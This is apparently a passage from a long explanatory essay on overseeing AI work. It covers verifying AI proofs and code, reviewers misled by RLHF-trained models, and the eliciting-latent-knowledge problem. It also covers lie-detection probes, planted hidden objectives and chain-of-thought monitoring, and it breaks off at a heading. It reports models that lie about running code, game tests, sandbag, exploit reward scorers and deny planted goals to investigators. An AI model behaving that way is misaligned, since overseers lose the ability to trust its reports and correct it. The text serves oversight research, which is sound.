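In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem that asks whether the equations for the motion of fluids always have well-behaved solutions. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that the model took about 88 hours to find the solution and another 17 to formalise and verify it. Checking took about a fifth as long as finding the solution. A month later, a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge showed that the formal proof, written in Lean, doesn't correspond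 to the proof in the accompanying paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code does reflect a solution, and that OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. Even if they are right, mathematicians had been working through the paper believing that its proof had been verified in Lean.

The other case concerns Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe the forces between particles. A Millennium Prize problem asks for a proof that the theory has a sound mathematical construction and a property called a mass gap. In late October OpenAI said its model had proved the first part. The company gave the 1,147-page proof to a committee of five physicists, who at first kept it private and later released the Lean code.

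Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist and a severe critic of the announcement, argued in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the result isn't the existence the prize asks for. The official description of the problem excludes "weak existence", in which an author shows that a series of approximations has a limit without establishing the properties the limit should have. Woit says the Lean code proves existence only in this weak sense. He objects to what was proved rather than to the validity of the proof, and running Lean's kernel can't settle that objection. In a later post, *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, he described the committee's assessments of this part of the work as mainly checking that the Lean code agrees with the claims in words. He meant this as a criticism, but people have to do that check because the kernel can't.

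### Tests that reject correct programs

Few kinds of work come with a statement that Lean can check. The usual mechanical check for a program is a set of tests, each of which runs the program on one input and compares the result with the expected one. Tests can fail good work, and they cover only the inputs that somebody thought of. If the tests for a sorting program try three lists, a program that only stores those three answers will pass.

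SWE-bench Verified, long a standard measure of coding ability, gives a model real problems from open-source software and runs tests on the changes it makes. It is called "Verified" because developers screened its tasks by hand for faults such as tests that reject correct solutions. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the 500 tasks and found that at least 82 had such tests, which is 59.4% of those audited and about one in six of the whole benchmark.

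OpenAI had picked tasks that models often failed, so the 59.4% doesn't describe the benchmark as a whole. The audit was also more likely to find tests that reject good solutions than tests that accept bad ones, because tests that accept bad solutions mostly show up among the passes, which the audit left out. An overseer has more reason to fear tests that accept bad solutions. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, and a model that remembers a solution can pass the test without being able to solve the problem.

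A developer who used such tests as a reward would be training models to guess what the test writer had in mind. The tests take almost no resources to run, but their quality is limited by how well people wrote them.

### Expert readers and hurried ones

Even in mathematics, people have to check a proof by reading it if it isn't written in Lean. In *First Proof*, a challenge from February 2026, leading mathematicians set ten research-level problems that they had already solved. OpenAI ran an internal model on all ten. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) noted that such proofs are hard to verify without expert review. After hearing from experts, the company thought at least five of its attempts were likely correct. The experts had rejected one that it had been confident about, and several were still under review, as Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reported. People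 who already know a solution are probably the best placed reviewers, and they still needed time. The October release had about seventy times as many manuscripts, on problems for which nobody had a solution to compare them with.

Most overseers lack both the expertise and the time to check AI work thoroughly. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues tested how well such people judge a model trained on human approval. Subjects had three to ten minutes to decide whether a model had correctly answered a question about a long passage or solved a programming problem. The experimenters knew the right answers, so they could compare approval with correctness. After the training, the models convinced people more often but were no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24.1 percentage points on the reading questions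 and 18.3 on the programming problems. Some wrong answers came with selective or invented evidence, and some faulty programs passed every test the subjects wrote.

The effect may have come partly from faults in the experiment. Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll later reviewed the code and concluded that bugs had made the training unrealistic and easy to game. When they corrected the bugs in one of the experiments, they didn't find the effect. Goodhart's law is still a reason to expect a similar effect, but the 2024 numbers are a poor estimate of its size in an ordinary training run.

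Overseers may run out of time to check AI work well before the work exceeds their expertise. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, note that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. They quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who says "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Another OpenAI researcher, who posts as roon, says that people were still reading the code perhaps one or one and a half model generations earlier, but that the only choice now is to have a second copy of the model read what the first one wrote. Even if overseers could understand all of this code, there is too much of it for them to read.

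Bodkin and colleagues found that in leading open-source AI projects, where reviews are public, output had grown while human review comments per line of code had fallen. The rate was far lower for code from automated accounts. Comments are an imperfect measure, since a reviewer can read carefully and have nothing to say. There is also some evidence that relying on AI makes people worse at checking. In randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026), which Bodkin and colleagues cite, developers who used AI while learning a new programming library understood it less well and were worse at reading and debugging code.

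As a remedy, Bodkin and colleagues propose that AI companies let independent auditors test whether anyone understands the work. An auditor would pick a contribution, such as a change to how a model is trained, and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from an AI, much as in a thesis defence. They would need to understand its design and how the code behaves thoroughly, but wouldn't have to explain the inner workings of the resulting model. If they failed, work on the contribution would stop until they could explain it. Passing the audit would show that somebody had been in a position to notice a problem, but not that the work is sound, because people can understand a piece of work thoroughly and still be wrong about it.

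### Whether models check better than they answer

If people can't read everything, another model can read some of it. This helps most if models are better at checking answers than at producing them, a difference researchers call the generation-verification gap. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, distinguish three versions. The computational gap is the one in the P versus NP question. The aesthetic gap is the difference between recognising great prose and writing it. The factual gap, which they measured, is the difference between, for example, answering "Is Paris the capital of France?" and answering "What is the capital of France?"

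They score generation by the probability that the model gives the right answer. For verification they use

U = (1 − α) · P(accepts a right answer) + α · P(rejects a wrong answer),

where α is the share of proposed answers that are wrong. The choice of α matters. If only one proposal in ten is wrong, a model that says yes to everything scores 0.9 and is useless. The researchers therefore subtract whatever a model could score by always giving the more common verdict.

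Nobody outside AI companies knows how often a given fact appeared in a commercial model's training data, so Davidson and colleagues made up their own facts, such as a cure for a disease that doesn't exist. They wrote 25 in each of six subject areas and trained eight open models on paraphrases of them, a smaller and a larger model from each of four families. The models learned to verify a fact before they could state it. With enough training, most of them closed this gap, and the larger ones did so faster. One of the smaller models, with 3.8 billion weights, still had a gap at the end. When the researchers then trained the models on unrelated facts, the ability to state the original facts collapsed, while the ability to verify them declined more slowly.

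The models were worse at verifying facts that had changed. After training on a new answer, they stopped giving the old answer, but when asked whether each was correct, they accepted both. Nothing in their training indicated that the old answer was now wrong. A model used as a checker could therefore approve a claim that it would no longer make itself.

The same pattern appeared in commercial models, on real facts that vary widely in how much has been written about them. Davidson and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT 5.4 and Google's Gemini 3 families on stock prices, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 gave the right score 50% of the time. When checking proposed scores, it accepted 80% of the right ones and rejected 88% of the wrong ones, which is 84% accuracy if the two are equally common. Comparing 84% with 50% overstates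 how much better the model is at verification, though, because random guessing would get half of the verification questions right but almost none of the scores.

Even so, the checking is useful. Suppose the model checked its own answers, half of which are right, and rejected its own mistakes as often as it rejected the planted ones. Then 87% of the answers it accepted would be right, by the formula for sending work back. The real figure is probably lower, because the model is likely to rate its own mistakes as plausible.

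On factual questions, the gap shrinks with scale. It was wider in the smaller, cheaper versions of both commercial families, and narrow for large models on well-documented facts, because those models can state the answer themselves. Letting the models reason for longer didn't close it. In the GPT 5.4 family, more reasoning made the models more likely to accept both right and wrong statements, which is a problem when a checker's main job is to reject bad work. The smaller versions had a similar weakness, because they lost more of the ability to reject incorrect statements than of the ability to accept correct ones.

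A second opinion from another company's model helps less than it would if the two models' errors were independent. On questions about stock prices, GPT 5.4 and a Gemini 3 model were each right more than 90% of the time, but they were wrong on the same questions more than twice as often as expected by chance. All of these tests concern single facts and compare a model with itself, so they don't show how well a person or a weaker model can check a stronger one.

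### Research that nobody can grade

Safety research on AI models is harder to check than any of this, because parts of it have no agreed answer. Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, who distinguished crisp tasks from fuzzy ones, apply that distinction to a common plan for automating the research. Developers start with a model they have confirmed isn't scheming. That model helps them study its successor, and they combine the evidence into an overall estimate of the probability that the successor isn't scheming either. If the estimate is high enough, the successor helps study the next model, and so on.

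The plan could fail because a scheming model sabotages the work, or because nobody finds a way to make the next model safe, though in that case the developers would at least know. The paper is about a third kind of failure, in which the research is wrong but convinces everyone, without any sabotage. This could happen because models are trained on reviewers' approval, or because different pieces of evidence share the same flaw.

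Human research contains undetected errors too, and science has progressed anyway. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in the aether, a medium that was supposed to carry light waves, until Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 led them to abandon it. The mistake did little damage in the meantime. Bowkis and colleagues argue that safety research can't count on correcting its errors so harmlessly, because deploying a dangerous model may be what reveals that an assessment was wrong.

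They also expect errors to spread further in automated research. At present, people define most measures of safety and models try to improve the scores. If models come to define the measures as well, a flaw in one measure will affect every project that optimises for it. An overseer with too many papers to read might ask a model to pick the few that matter most. That would make the evidence easier to combine, but the overseer would have to trust the model's choice.

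The paper makes an argument and reports no experiment. Its evidence about current models comes from errors that people caught, and it concedes that misaligned behaviour is often easy to catch today because models tend to state their intentions in the chain of thought or do something obviously deceptive. It suggests ways to test its argument. Researchers could give non-experts work that an expert can grade, and measure how much different kinds of AI assistance improve the non-experts' judgement. Or one team could have a model hide errors in research papers while another team tries to find them with its own AI assistance.

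### Judging the work and judging its source

All the checks so far look mainly at the work. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Joe Carlsmith calls this output-focused evaluation and contrasts it with process-focused evaluation, which looks at whatever produced the work. For example, a reader who wants to know whether a string theory textbook is accurate can try to follow the physics, or can ask who wrote it and whether other physicists reviewed it.

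Most real judgements combine evidence from the work itself with evidence about whoever produced it. In one of Carlsmith's examples, a detective believes an alibi because it is detailed and consistent, and because this suspect probably couldn't have invented such a story. The same alibi from a superintelligence would be much weaker evidence. In another example, an employer's code review catches innocent mistakes but not bugs that an employee has deliberately hidden. The review may still be good enough if the employer has separate grounds for thinking the employee isn't hiding any.

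Carlsmith sorts research into three groups by how people evaluate it. In the first, researchers try to improve a number, such as a measure of how well a model predicts text. In the second, which he calls normal science, the questions are vaguer, such as whether an experiment was well designed or what its result means. People have a good record of answering these questions because they can run further experiments or check the mathematics, and he counts mathematics itself as normal science for this reason. The third group is conceptual research, such as philosophy and forecasting the distant future, where people can only think about a claim and argue over it. People have a much weaker record in this group, and experts continue to disagree.

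A lot of alignment research is normal science by this standard, and Carlsmith is fairly optimistic that people can evaluate it when AI systems do it. Experimenters have far better access to a neural network than neuroscientists have to a brain. Experiments on networks run at computer speed, often need less computing than research on making models more capable, and usually suggest further testable predictions. Companies also want to automate biology and physics, which pose similar evaluation problems, so a lot of money will go into solving them.

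Carlsmith is more worried about conceptual alignment research, but thinks automated experiments could improve how people check it. Researchers could keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields can use the model to reproduce them. They could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and measure whether AI assistance helps readers find them. Carlsmith doubts that such assistance can overcome every gap, such as the one facing a large team of average gig workers trying to evaluate new work in string theory. But his goal is to get research as good as that of the best human experts from models that can produce it, which requires less than the ability to check a superintelligence.

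Bowkis and colleagues would accept much of this but be less reassured. They point out that even experiments that look clear-cut involve many small judgements. For instance, a model searching another model for bad behaviour has to decide which behaviours to look for and how to interpret what it finds. Carlsmith replies to this kind of worry that interpretations make predictions of their own. Most do, but nobody can safely test the most important prediction, that a model which does well in the laboratory will also behave well when the stakes are real. Carlsmith says that combining the evidence into a case for a model's safety is partly conceptual work, and that a failed training run can be repeated, while there might not be time for another try after a mistake in a safety case. His optimism therefore applies to most of the experiments, but much less to the final decision to trust the model.

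For that decision he looks to process-focused evidence, some of which comes from behaviour. If people can grade problems at two levels of difficulty but not at a third, they can train a model on the easiest level and test it on the next. The result gives them some evidence of how well it will do on the third, unless the model is deliberately misleading them. The rest comes from examining the model's reasoning and internal workings. In the extreme case, an overseer who could see what a model was trying to do would have strong evidence that it was doing its best, even if they couldn't follow the result. That would rule out sabotage, but a model doing its best can still make the honest errors that Bowkis and colleagues describe.

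## Reading a model's weights and activations

An overseer who can't tell whether a piece of work is good may still learn something from the computation that produced it. Getting the weights and activations takes no skill, but they only help once somebody decodes them into a claim about the model, such as "it noticed the bug and left it out of the report". The overseer then needs a reason to believe that the claim matches what happened inside the model, and usually has no other record to check it against.

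For every fragment of text, each layer of a large model (one round of its arithmetic) produces thousands of numbers, called activations, and nobody chose what any of them should mean. A decoder that interprets them can report something that isn't there, or something that is there but doesn't affect the model's answer. For example, the activations may contain enough information to guess a user's first language, even if the model doesn't use it when writing the answer.

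### How to build a probe

The simplest decoder is a probe, a small classifier that reads one property from a model's activations. Researchers who want a probe for false statements build it in four steps:

1. They collect transcripts in which a model says something true or something false, and label each one.
2. They run the model over every transcript and save its activations at chosen layers and points in the text.
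3. They fit a classifier that predicts the label from the activations. The model's own weights stay the same.
4. They test the classifier on kinds of falsehood that weren't in the training data.

In a linear probe, the classifier multiplies each activation by a coefficient, adds up the results and converts the sum to a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b)).

Here h is the list of activations, w is the list of coefficients, b is a constant, and p is the estimated probability that the statement is false. Suppose h is (0.5, −1.2, 2), w is (2, 1, 0.5) and b is −0.3. Multiplying each activation by its coefficient and adding the results and the constant gives 0.5, so p is about 0.62. Fitting the probe means adjusting w and b until p is close to 1 for the false statements and close to 0 for the true ones.

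The fourth step matters because a probe with thousands of coefficients can separate the labelled cases by anything that happens to differ between them. If the false statements mostly came from long conversations, the probe might learn to detect length. It would then score well on similar data but miss false statements in short conversations. Researchers usually report the results as an AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

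Testing on new cases can't remove every such problem, because the person who labels those cases can only label what they understand.

### The diamond in the vault

The best-known account of this difficulty is a thought experiment in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021). An AI system operates a building full of sensors and machinery to protect a diamond. One part of the system, the predictor, uses the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions to predict what the camera will show next. The system searches for actions whose predicted footage looks good to people, then carries them out.

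Some of these sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow. One of them might replace the diamond with a fake, or tamper with the camera so that it shows a diamond whatever happens in the room. The footage would look perfect, but the predictor must somehow represent the tampering to work out what the camera would show afterwards, so it already contains the information the owner needs.

To extract information from the predictor, the owner attaches a "reporter", an extra output that uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" The owner trains the reporter on scenes people fully understand, perhaps ones in which a weak AI runs the vault and tampers only in obvious ways. The owner hopes the reporter will then answer honestly about scenes nobody understands.

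At least two different reporters would do well in this training. A *direct translator* translates the predictor's internal information about the room into human terms. A *human simulator* predicts what a person would conclude from the footage and the actions, and gives that answer. If the labels on 10,000 training scenes are all correct, both reporters match all 10,000, so the score can't favour the honest translator. If people mislabel 100 of the scenes, the human simulator reproduces their mistakes and still matches all 10,000 labels, while the direct translator matches only 9,900, so training favours the human simulator.

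Each label records what the labeller would conclude about a scene, so training can reward a reporter only for agreeing with the labeller. The two reporters give different answers only when the predictor knows something the labeller has missed. The owner wanted a reporter for precisely those scenes, but nobody can write correct labels for them.

Christiano and colleagues tried several ways around this problem. A trusted person could secretly tamper with the vault and then label the scene, so that the label includes something other observers missed. But a reporter that simulates a very thorough human could still detect this tampering, so it would answer correctly in training and still miss an attack based on physics that no human knows. AI assistants could teach people more physics, but training a network to predict something may take much less computing than training one that can also explain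 it.

Another idea was to reward reporters whose answers vary more. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample in which the reporter uses the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers to choose among stories a person would find plausible. The centre, where Christiano and his co-authors did this work, was looking for a method that works in the worst case, so one conceivable failure, however unlikely, was enough to reject a proposal. When it announced the prize in *Prizes for ELK proposals*, it had found a possible failure for every training strategy it had thought of.

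In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved a formal version of the argument. They call an answer honest if it is the most probable one given the model's beliefs. A variable is latent for an evaluator who can't observe it directly, even if they can see the evidence for it. For example, a drone's operator may receive all of its laser measurements and still be unable to work out the shapes of objects from them. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that a model can learn to predict, every model that performs optimally under all conditions will imitate the evaluator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some outside it, training may still produce a model that imitates them.

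The theorem doesn't give the probability of that outcome. It covers training that depends only on behaviour and doesn't favour one equally capable model over another. A developer who could measure honesty inside the model might favour some of these models over others, but would first need a trustworthy decoder. The theorem also assumes that the model and its developers divide the world into the same variables, so it doesn't cover a further problem raised by Christiano and colleagues, that a model might have no concept that corresponds to "diamond".

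Reading weights also has a limit. Theory shows that, under assumptions most cryptographers accept, someone could plant a behaviour in a network that no feasible analysis of the finished weights would reveal. Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* therefore proposes watching the network during training and recording structures as they form. The centre hopes to use these structures to estimate how often a model would fail catastrophically, without waiting for a failure to appear in a test. It has mostly set aside for now a related idea, detecting outputs that look good for the wrong reasons. The researcher who wrote the post couldn't say how such a detector would work.

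### Falsehoods that the text doesn't show

Thought experiments and theorems show that a decoder could learn to imitate its labellers, but experiments are needed to measure how often this happens in practice. In the largest experiment on lying, *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect knowing falsehoods, which are statements the model believes are false. This definition excludes honest mistakes and statements that are misleading but true.

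Their training set has 163,016 transcripts of 28 kinds, and half of the transcripts contain a knowing falsehood. Every label follows from the text or from common knowledge. For example, a model might read a tool's output and then misreport it. The researchers made about three-quarters of the transcripts by taking existing datasets and adding a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" and a true or false reply. They balanced the true and false cases for length, and estimated that 0.74% of the labels were wrong, using another model's judgement as the standard.

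The probes read activations from six layers. They range from groups of linear probes to a small neural network, the "axial" probe, which combines information across layers and across fragments of text. To check an agent at work, the researchers pause it after each action, append a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?", and fill in the answer, once as "No" and once as "Yes". They then compare the probe's scores for the two answers. The method therefore also relies on the developer's ability to write the model's answers for it.

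The first experiment compared the probes with monitors that read only text. In two sets of simulated jobs, SHADE-Arena and BashArena, some agents had a secret instruction to do something harmful alongside an ordinary task. The text monitors were language models that read the agent's actions, but not its reasoning or secret instructions. The best probes had an AUROC of 0.987 on SHADE-Arena and 0.980 on BashArena, against 0.977 and 0.976 for the best text monitors. The difference was larger when the threshold was strict enough to limit false alarms to 1% of innocent steps. At that threshold, the best probe on Qwen3.5-397B, the largest Qwen model tested, caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the later steps in harmful episodes than a monitor based on Kimi K3. The probe also took far less compute to run.

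The text monitors were handicapped by not seeing the agent's written reasoning, and the commercial models among them did poorly because their providers blocked many of the requests. The probes may also have benefited from traces of the secret instruction in the agent's activations, which an agent with a motive of its own wouldn't have. But a probe that detected only the instruction wouldn't have done well, because it would also have flagged the innocent early steps of the same episodes, which counted as negatives.

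A false-alarm rate of 1% per step also adds up over a long job. If the alarms were independent, an honest agent would have a 63% chance of setting off at least one in 100 steps. Hollinsworth and colleagues acknowledge that false alarms may be a problem in real use.

Their other tests come closer to the vault problem, because the visible answer doesn't show whether the model believes it. In one, they asked a model the same exam question ten times and kept the question if the model gave the same answer every time. Then they added a hint that pointed to a different answer. When the model switched answers without mentioning the hint, they asked whether it would have answered the same way without the hint. On Qwen models with at least 9 billion weights, the axial probe distinguished false replies from true ones almost perfectly.

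Another test used 90 politically sensitive questions on which models developed in China often repeat the official position. All four kinds of probe had an AUROC of at least 0.98 on every model except the smallest. A well-informed reader could spot many of these falsehoods in the text, so the test simulates an overseer whose only other models share the same censorship. The test was easier than real use because the researchers left out answers that were neither clearly truthful nor clearly deceptive.

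The hardest test used eight versions of a 27-billion-weight Qwen model, each trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny having it. One version made up citations when asked about AI safety. It lies if it denies having this goal, but a version with a different goal can give the same denial honestly. Probes trained on the 163,016 transcripts distinguished false denials from honest ones with an AUROC between 0.904 and 0.997 for five versions, 0.81 and 0.83 for two others, and 0.63 for the last. Earlier in 2026, Cooney and colleagues had found probes ineffective in this setting, so the choice of data and probe seems to matter a lot.

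A simpler method did about as well on the hidden goals. A model that answers "No" still assigns some probability to "Yes", and the balance between the two shifts when the denial is false. Measuring that balance gave a median AUROC of 0.913, against 0.908 for the axial probe. The researchers also kept only lies that a monitor could recognise from the model's written reasoning, which they then hid from the probe. Lies that leave no trace in the reasoning might be harder to detect.

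One of the eight versions steered questions about computer chips towards a fictional cloud company, and denied doing so, when its instructions said that the user was a business customer. For free users, it behaved like the original model. The probe caught 94% of the false denials to business customers, at a false-alarm rate of 2%, but only 2% of the denials to free users. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model in its free-user role may not "believe" it has the goal, so its denial isn't a knowing falsehood. An overseer who tested only that role would get a reassuring result even though the model misbehaves with business customers.

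They give a similar explanation for the version that scored 0.63, which had been trained to do badly at maths on purpose. They think it didn't believe it had this goal, and when they showed it an example of the behaviour, the AUROC rose to 0.93. That is plausible, but they looked for an explanation after the probe had failed, and part of their evidence came from another decoder. An overseer can't tell from a low score alone whether the probe missed a lie or there was no lie to find.

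The results are encouraging about the vault. Probes trained on falsehoods a reader could identify also detected many that the text didn't show, so they behaved more like direct translators than human simulators. But the researchers could score the probes only because they had another way to establish what the model believed, such as asking again without pressure. The researchers had no test for a fact that the model understands and people don't. Even a perfect probe of this kind would fail to flag an error that the model believes.

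### An observer inside the same model

A probe returns a number for one property that someone chose in advance. Overseers may want to ask questions in ordinary language, but asking the model directly is unreliable. In one example from *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026), an assistant claimed to have run code that it hadn't run, and repeated the claim when the user asked about it.

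One study added a third role to the conversation between user and assistant, an "observer" that answers questions about the assistant. The observer runs on the same weights and can use the activations from the assistant's work, so it has access to information that isn't in the transcript. The assistant never sees the questions put to the observer or its answers. Because the roles are separate, developers can train the observer only for accuracy while training the assistant to be helpful and pleasant.

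The observer's training begins with two kinds of question. In the first kind, the observer reads a user's message and predicts what the assistant will do. To establish the correct answers, the researchers sample five responses from the assistant, and another model writes questions and answers about them. The observer doesn't see these responses. In the second kind, the researchers instruct the assistant to adopt a trait, such as talking like a pirate, and the observer must identify the trait from the response without seeing the instruction.

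In a later stage, the observer learns to reason before it answers. For example, it might estimate how likely the assistant is to show some behaviour after a specific change to the user's message. The researchers compare the estimate with how often the assistant actually shows that behaviour, and reward the observer for being close. Throughout, they also train the assistant to keep responding as it did before, because the two roles share weights and the observer would otherwise learn to describe behaviour the assistant no longer had.

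A version of Qwen3.6-27B was tested on five kinds of problem that weren't in the training, including lying under pressure, cheating on coding tasks, and giving in to a user's opinion. The scores below are for answers without written reasoning.

| Method | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Observer | 0.907 |
| The same training applied to the assistant, with no observer role | 0.877 |
| General honesty training for the assistant | 0.864 |
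| Another, more capable model reads the transcript | 0.828 |
| Activation oracle (a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations) | 0.796 |
| Follow-up question to the untrained assistant | 0.776 |
| Two larger models trained on the observer's data | 0.684 and 0.647 |

The last row is the best evidence that access to the model's internals helps. The larger models in that row learned from the same questions and answers about the same assistant but didn't share its weights, and they did much worse. The observer may still be predicting what the assistant tends to do rather than reading its internal state, and the researchers say their experiments can't distinguish the two.

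Letting the observer reason first didn't help. After the second stage of training, it scored 0.823 with reasoning, about the same as a much larger outside model that reasoned about the transcript. The researchers suspect that a single stated percentage carries less information than the probabilities behind a "yes" or "no". The training also unexpectedly made the assistant itself easier to oversee. Ordinary follow-up questions scored 0.892 on the retrained assistant, nearly as high as the observer.

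This training avoids part of the problem with labels, because the observer's answers have to match what the assistant does rather than what a person would guess. But it works only for questions about behaviour, which researchers can settle by sampling, and sampling can't settle whether the diamond is still in the room. The experiments also covered only one model, some of the tests were small (40 cases for cheating on coding tasks), and none used a model with a planted hidden objective. The researchers advise developers not to use the observer's reports to train the assistant, in case it learns to evade them.

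*Foundation Models for Oversight*, from Transluce, a research organisation that studies AI oversight, proposes the same idea on a much larger scale. Researchers would write about 100,000 small programs, each running an experiment on a model, such as changing its activations and recording what it does. They would run every program on about 10,000 inputs and train an oversight model to predict the results. Transluce argues that such data can't be wrong, since the computer actually produced each result. However, many of the programs use another language model to judge the output, so the data would include that model's mistakes.

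### Turning activations into sentences

Another approach needs no questions at all. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of the model under study. One copy turns a list of activations h into a short text. The other sees only the text and tries to reconstruct the activations. Training adjusts both copies to reduce the average of

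‖h − ĥ‖²,

where ĥ is the reconstruction. If the second copy can recover the activations from the text alone, the text must contain much of the information in them. After training, the reconstructions captured 60–80% of the variation in the activations.

No one labels the activations with their meanings, so at this stage the system has no human labeller to imitate. But the objective also doesn't require the text to be true, or even readable. To keep the text readable, the researchers first train both copies on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the passages that produced the activations, and they penalise large departures from that starting point.

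The resulting explanations contain invented details. For example, an explanation for a passage about a historical dynasty might include the false claim that the passage names a particular king. The general theme is usually right, and a claim that recurs across neighbouring fragments is more likely to be true. The researchers therefore read the explanations for themes and then check them in other ways.

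One check is to change the activations and see whether the model's behaviour changes to match. When Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme for "grab it", the explanation of its activations suggested that the model was already planning to end on "rabbit". The researchers replaced the rabbit in the explanation with a mouse, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own. About half the time, the model then ended the line as intended, with words such as "mouse" or "house". This is evidence that the model was using the plan, at least in part, because the edit would not have had this effect if the decoder had found only irrelevant information.

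The explanations also helped researchers find a fault in the training data. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian, and the explanations suggested that it had decided the user was really a Russian speaker. That led the researchers to training examples in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in the original language. These examples confirmed the reading, but it is harder to confirm a reading that the model suspects it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that such readings were more common in tests than in real use, and became rarer when they made the tests more realistic. Anthropic, where they did the work, reports such readings in under 1% of the real conversations it examined.

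### Looking for a planted objective

A tougher test for a decoder is to give investigators a model with a secret and see whether they can find the secret. In 2025, Anthropic trained a model to exploit known flaws in the systems that score AI outputs, and not to reveal that objective. Four teams investigated the model without knowing the objective. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reports that several teams found it but relied heavily on samples of the training data, and that the team without the data failed. The result is therefore better evidence that having the training data helps than that reading the activations does.

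Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, ran a much larger test with an AI investigator. They planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country, in versions of the model Llama 3.3 70B. They made 56 models by varying how they planted each behaviour and how they trained the model to hide it. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses about the planted behaviour. It succeeded if any guess was right. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools.

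The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs using ordinary conversation alone. The best tools relied on the overseer's control over the model's input and didn't use activations. They had a helper model write many varied prompts for the target, and then made the target continue a raw piece of text, write the user's next message, or carry on from an opening the investigator had chosen. These tools raised the success rate to between 51.6% and 58.0%.

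Tools that read or changed activations helped much less. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had the weaker training against confession. They made almost no difference on models that had learned from examples of the behaviour. One tool, which pushed the activations in a direction associated with honesty, lowered the overall success rate to 22.3%.

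The investigator's poor use of the tools was part of the problem. Some tools did well when researchers tested them separately, but the investigator neglected them, couldn't pick out relevant results from the noise, or failed to turn good evidence into the right guess. A more capable investigator might do better.

Text explanations of activations are easier to use, and they did better on a version of the 2025 game. Investigators had to find the hidden motivation behind dozens of odd habits in a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5, such as adding chocolate to every recipe. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that AI investigators with the explanations found it more often than those with other tools, and could find it without the training data. They tested only that one planted motivation, and the AuditBench comparison, which covered 56 models, didn't include this method.

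These results are compatible with the high scores of the falsehood probes. Hollinsworth and colleagues asked each model about a specific goal, so the probe only had to detect whether the denial was false. An investigator in AuditBench had to think of the behaviour first. Confirming a suspicion is easier than forming one, and a probe doesn't help an overseer who never asks about the relevant behaviour.

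### Whether larger models are harder to read

The clearest evidence on model size favours the overseer. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested nine models, mostly from the Qwen3.5 and Nemotron-3 families, and almost every probe did better on the larger members of a family. Probes on larger models were also less sensitive to the wording of the follow-up question. Rewording it changed the AUROC on SHADE-Arena by as much as 0.33 on the smallest Qwen model, but by at most 0.06 on models with 9 billion weights or more. One possible reason is that larger models represent more clearly what is true and what they have just done, which makes both easier for a probe to detect.

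Simple probes may not be enough, however. On Kimi K3, the groups of linear probes scored 0.89 on SHADE-Arena, while the two kinds of probe that combine information across many layers and fragments of text scored 0.98. The probes were still improving with more training data when the researchers ran out of it, so these figures probably aren't the limit for any of the models.

No trend with model size is known for the other methods. The introspective training used one model, and the main AuditBench results all come from versions of another. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their decoders on three Claude models. The explanations became more informative during training on each, but that doesn't show whether larger models are easier to explain.

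Size is also only a rough substitute for the capability gap. In all of these experiments, the researchers knew or could find out the right answer, even if they hid it from the decoder. The probe results show that the kinds of lies people can verify become easier to detect in larger models. Whether the same is true of knowledge that no person could have labelled is unknown, because nobody can score that test.

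## Reading a model's written reasoning

Many current models write a chain of thought, sometimes many pages long, before they answer. An overseer can read it without a probe or any other decoder. If a model writes that it will delete a failing test instead of fixing the program, the overseer can find the problem by reading that sentence.

Models do this because it makes them better at hard tasks. At first, people asked for step-by-step reasoning in the prompt, and later developers began to train for it. In the system card for its o1 models, OpenAI (2024) described using large-scale reinforcement learning to teach them to reason in a chain of thought. In this kind of training, the model attempts many problems and is rewarded for correct answers, which makes whatever it wrote before those answers more likely.

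That reward doesn't require the text to be readable. The text is readable because models learn from human writing first, so they tend to use words in their notes much as people do. In the talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Tomek Korbak (2025) counted this as luck. A developer who changes a model's design or training will still have its weights, but the model may write less, or write something nobody can follow.

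### Faithful text and monitorable text

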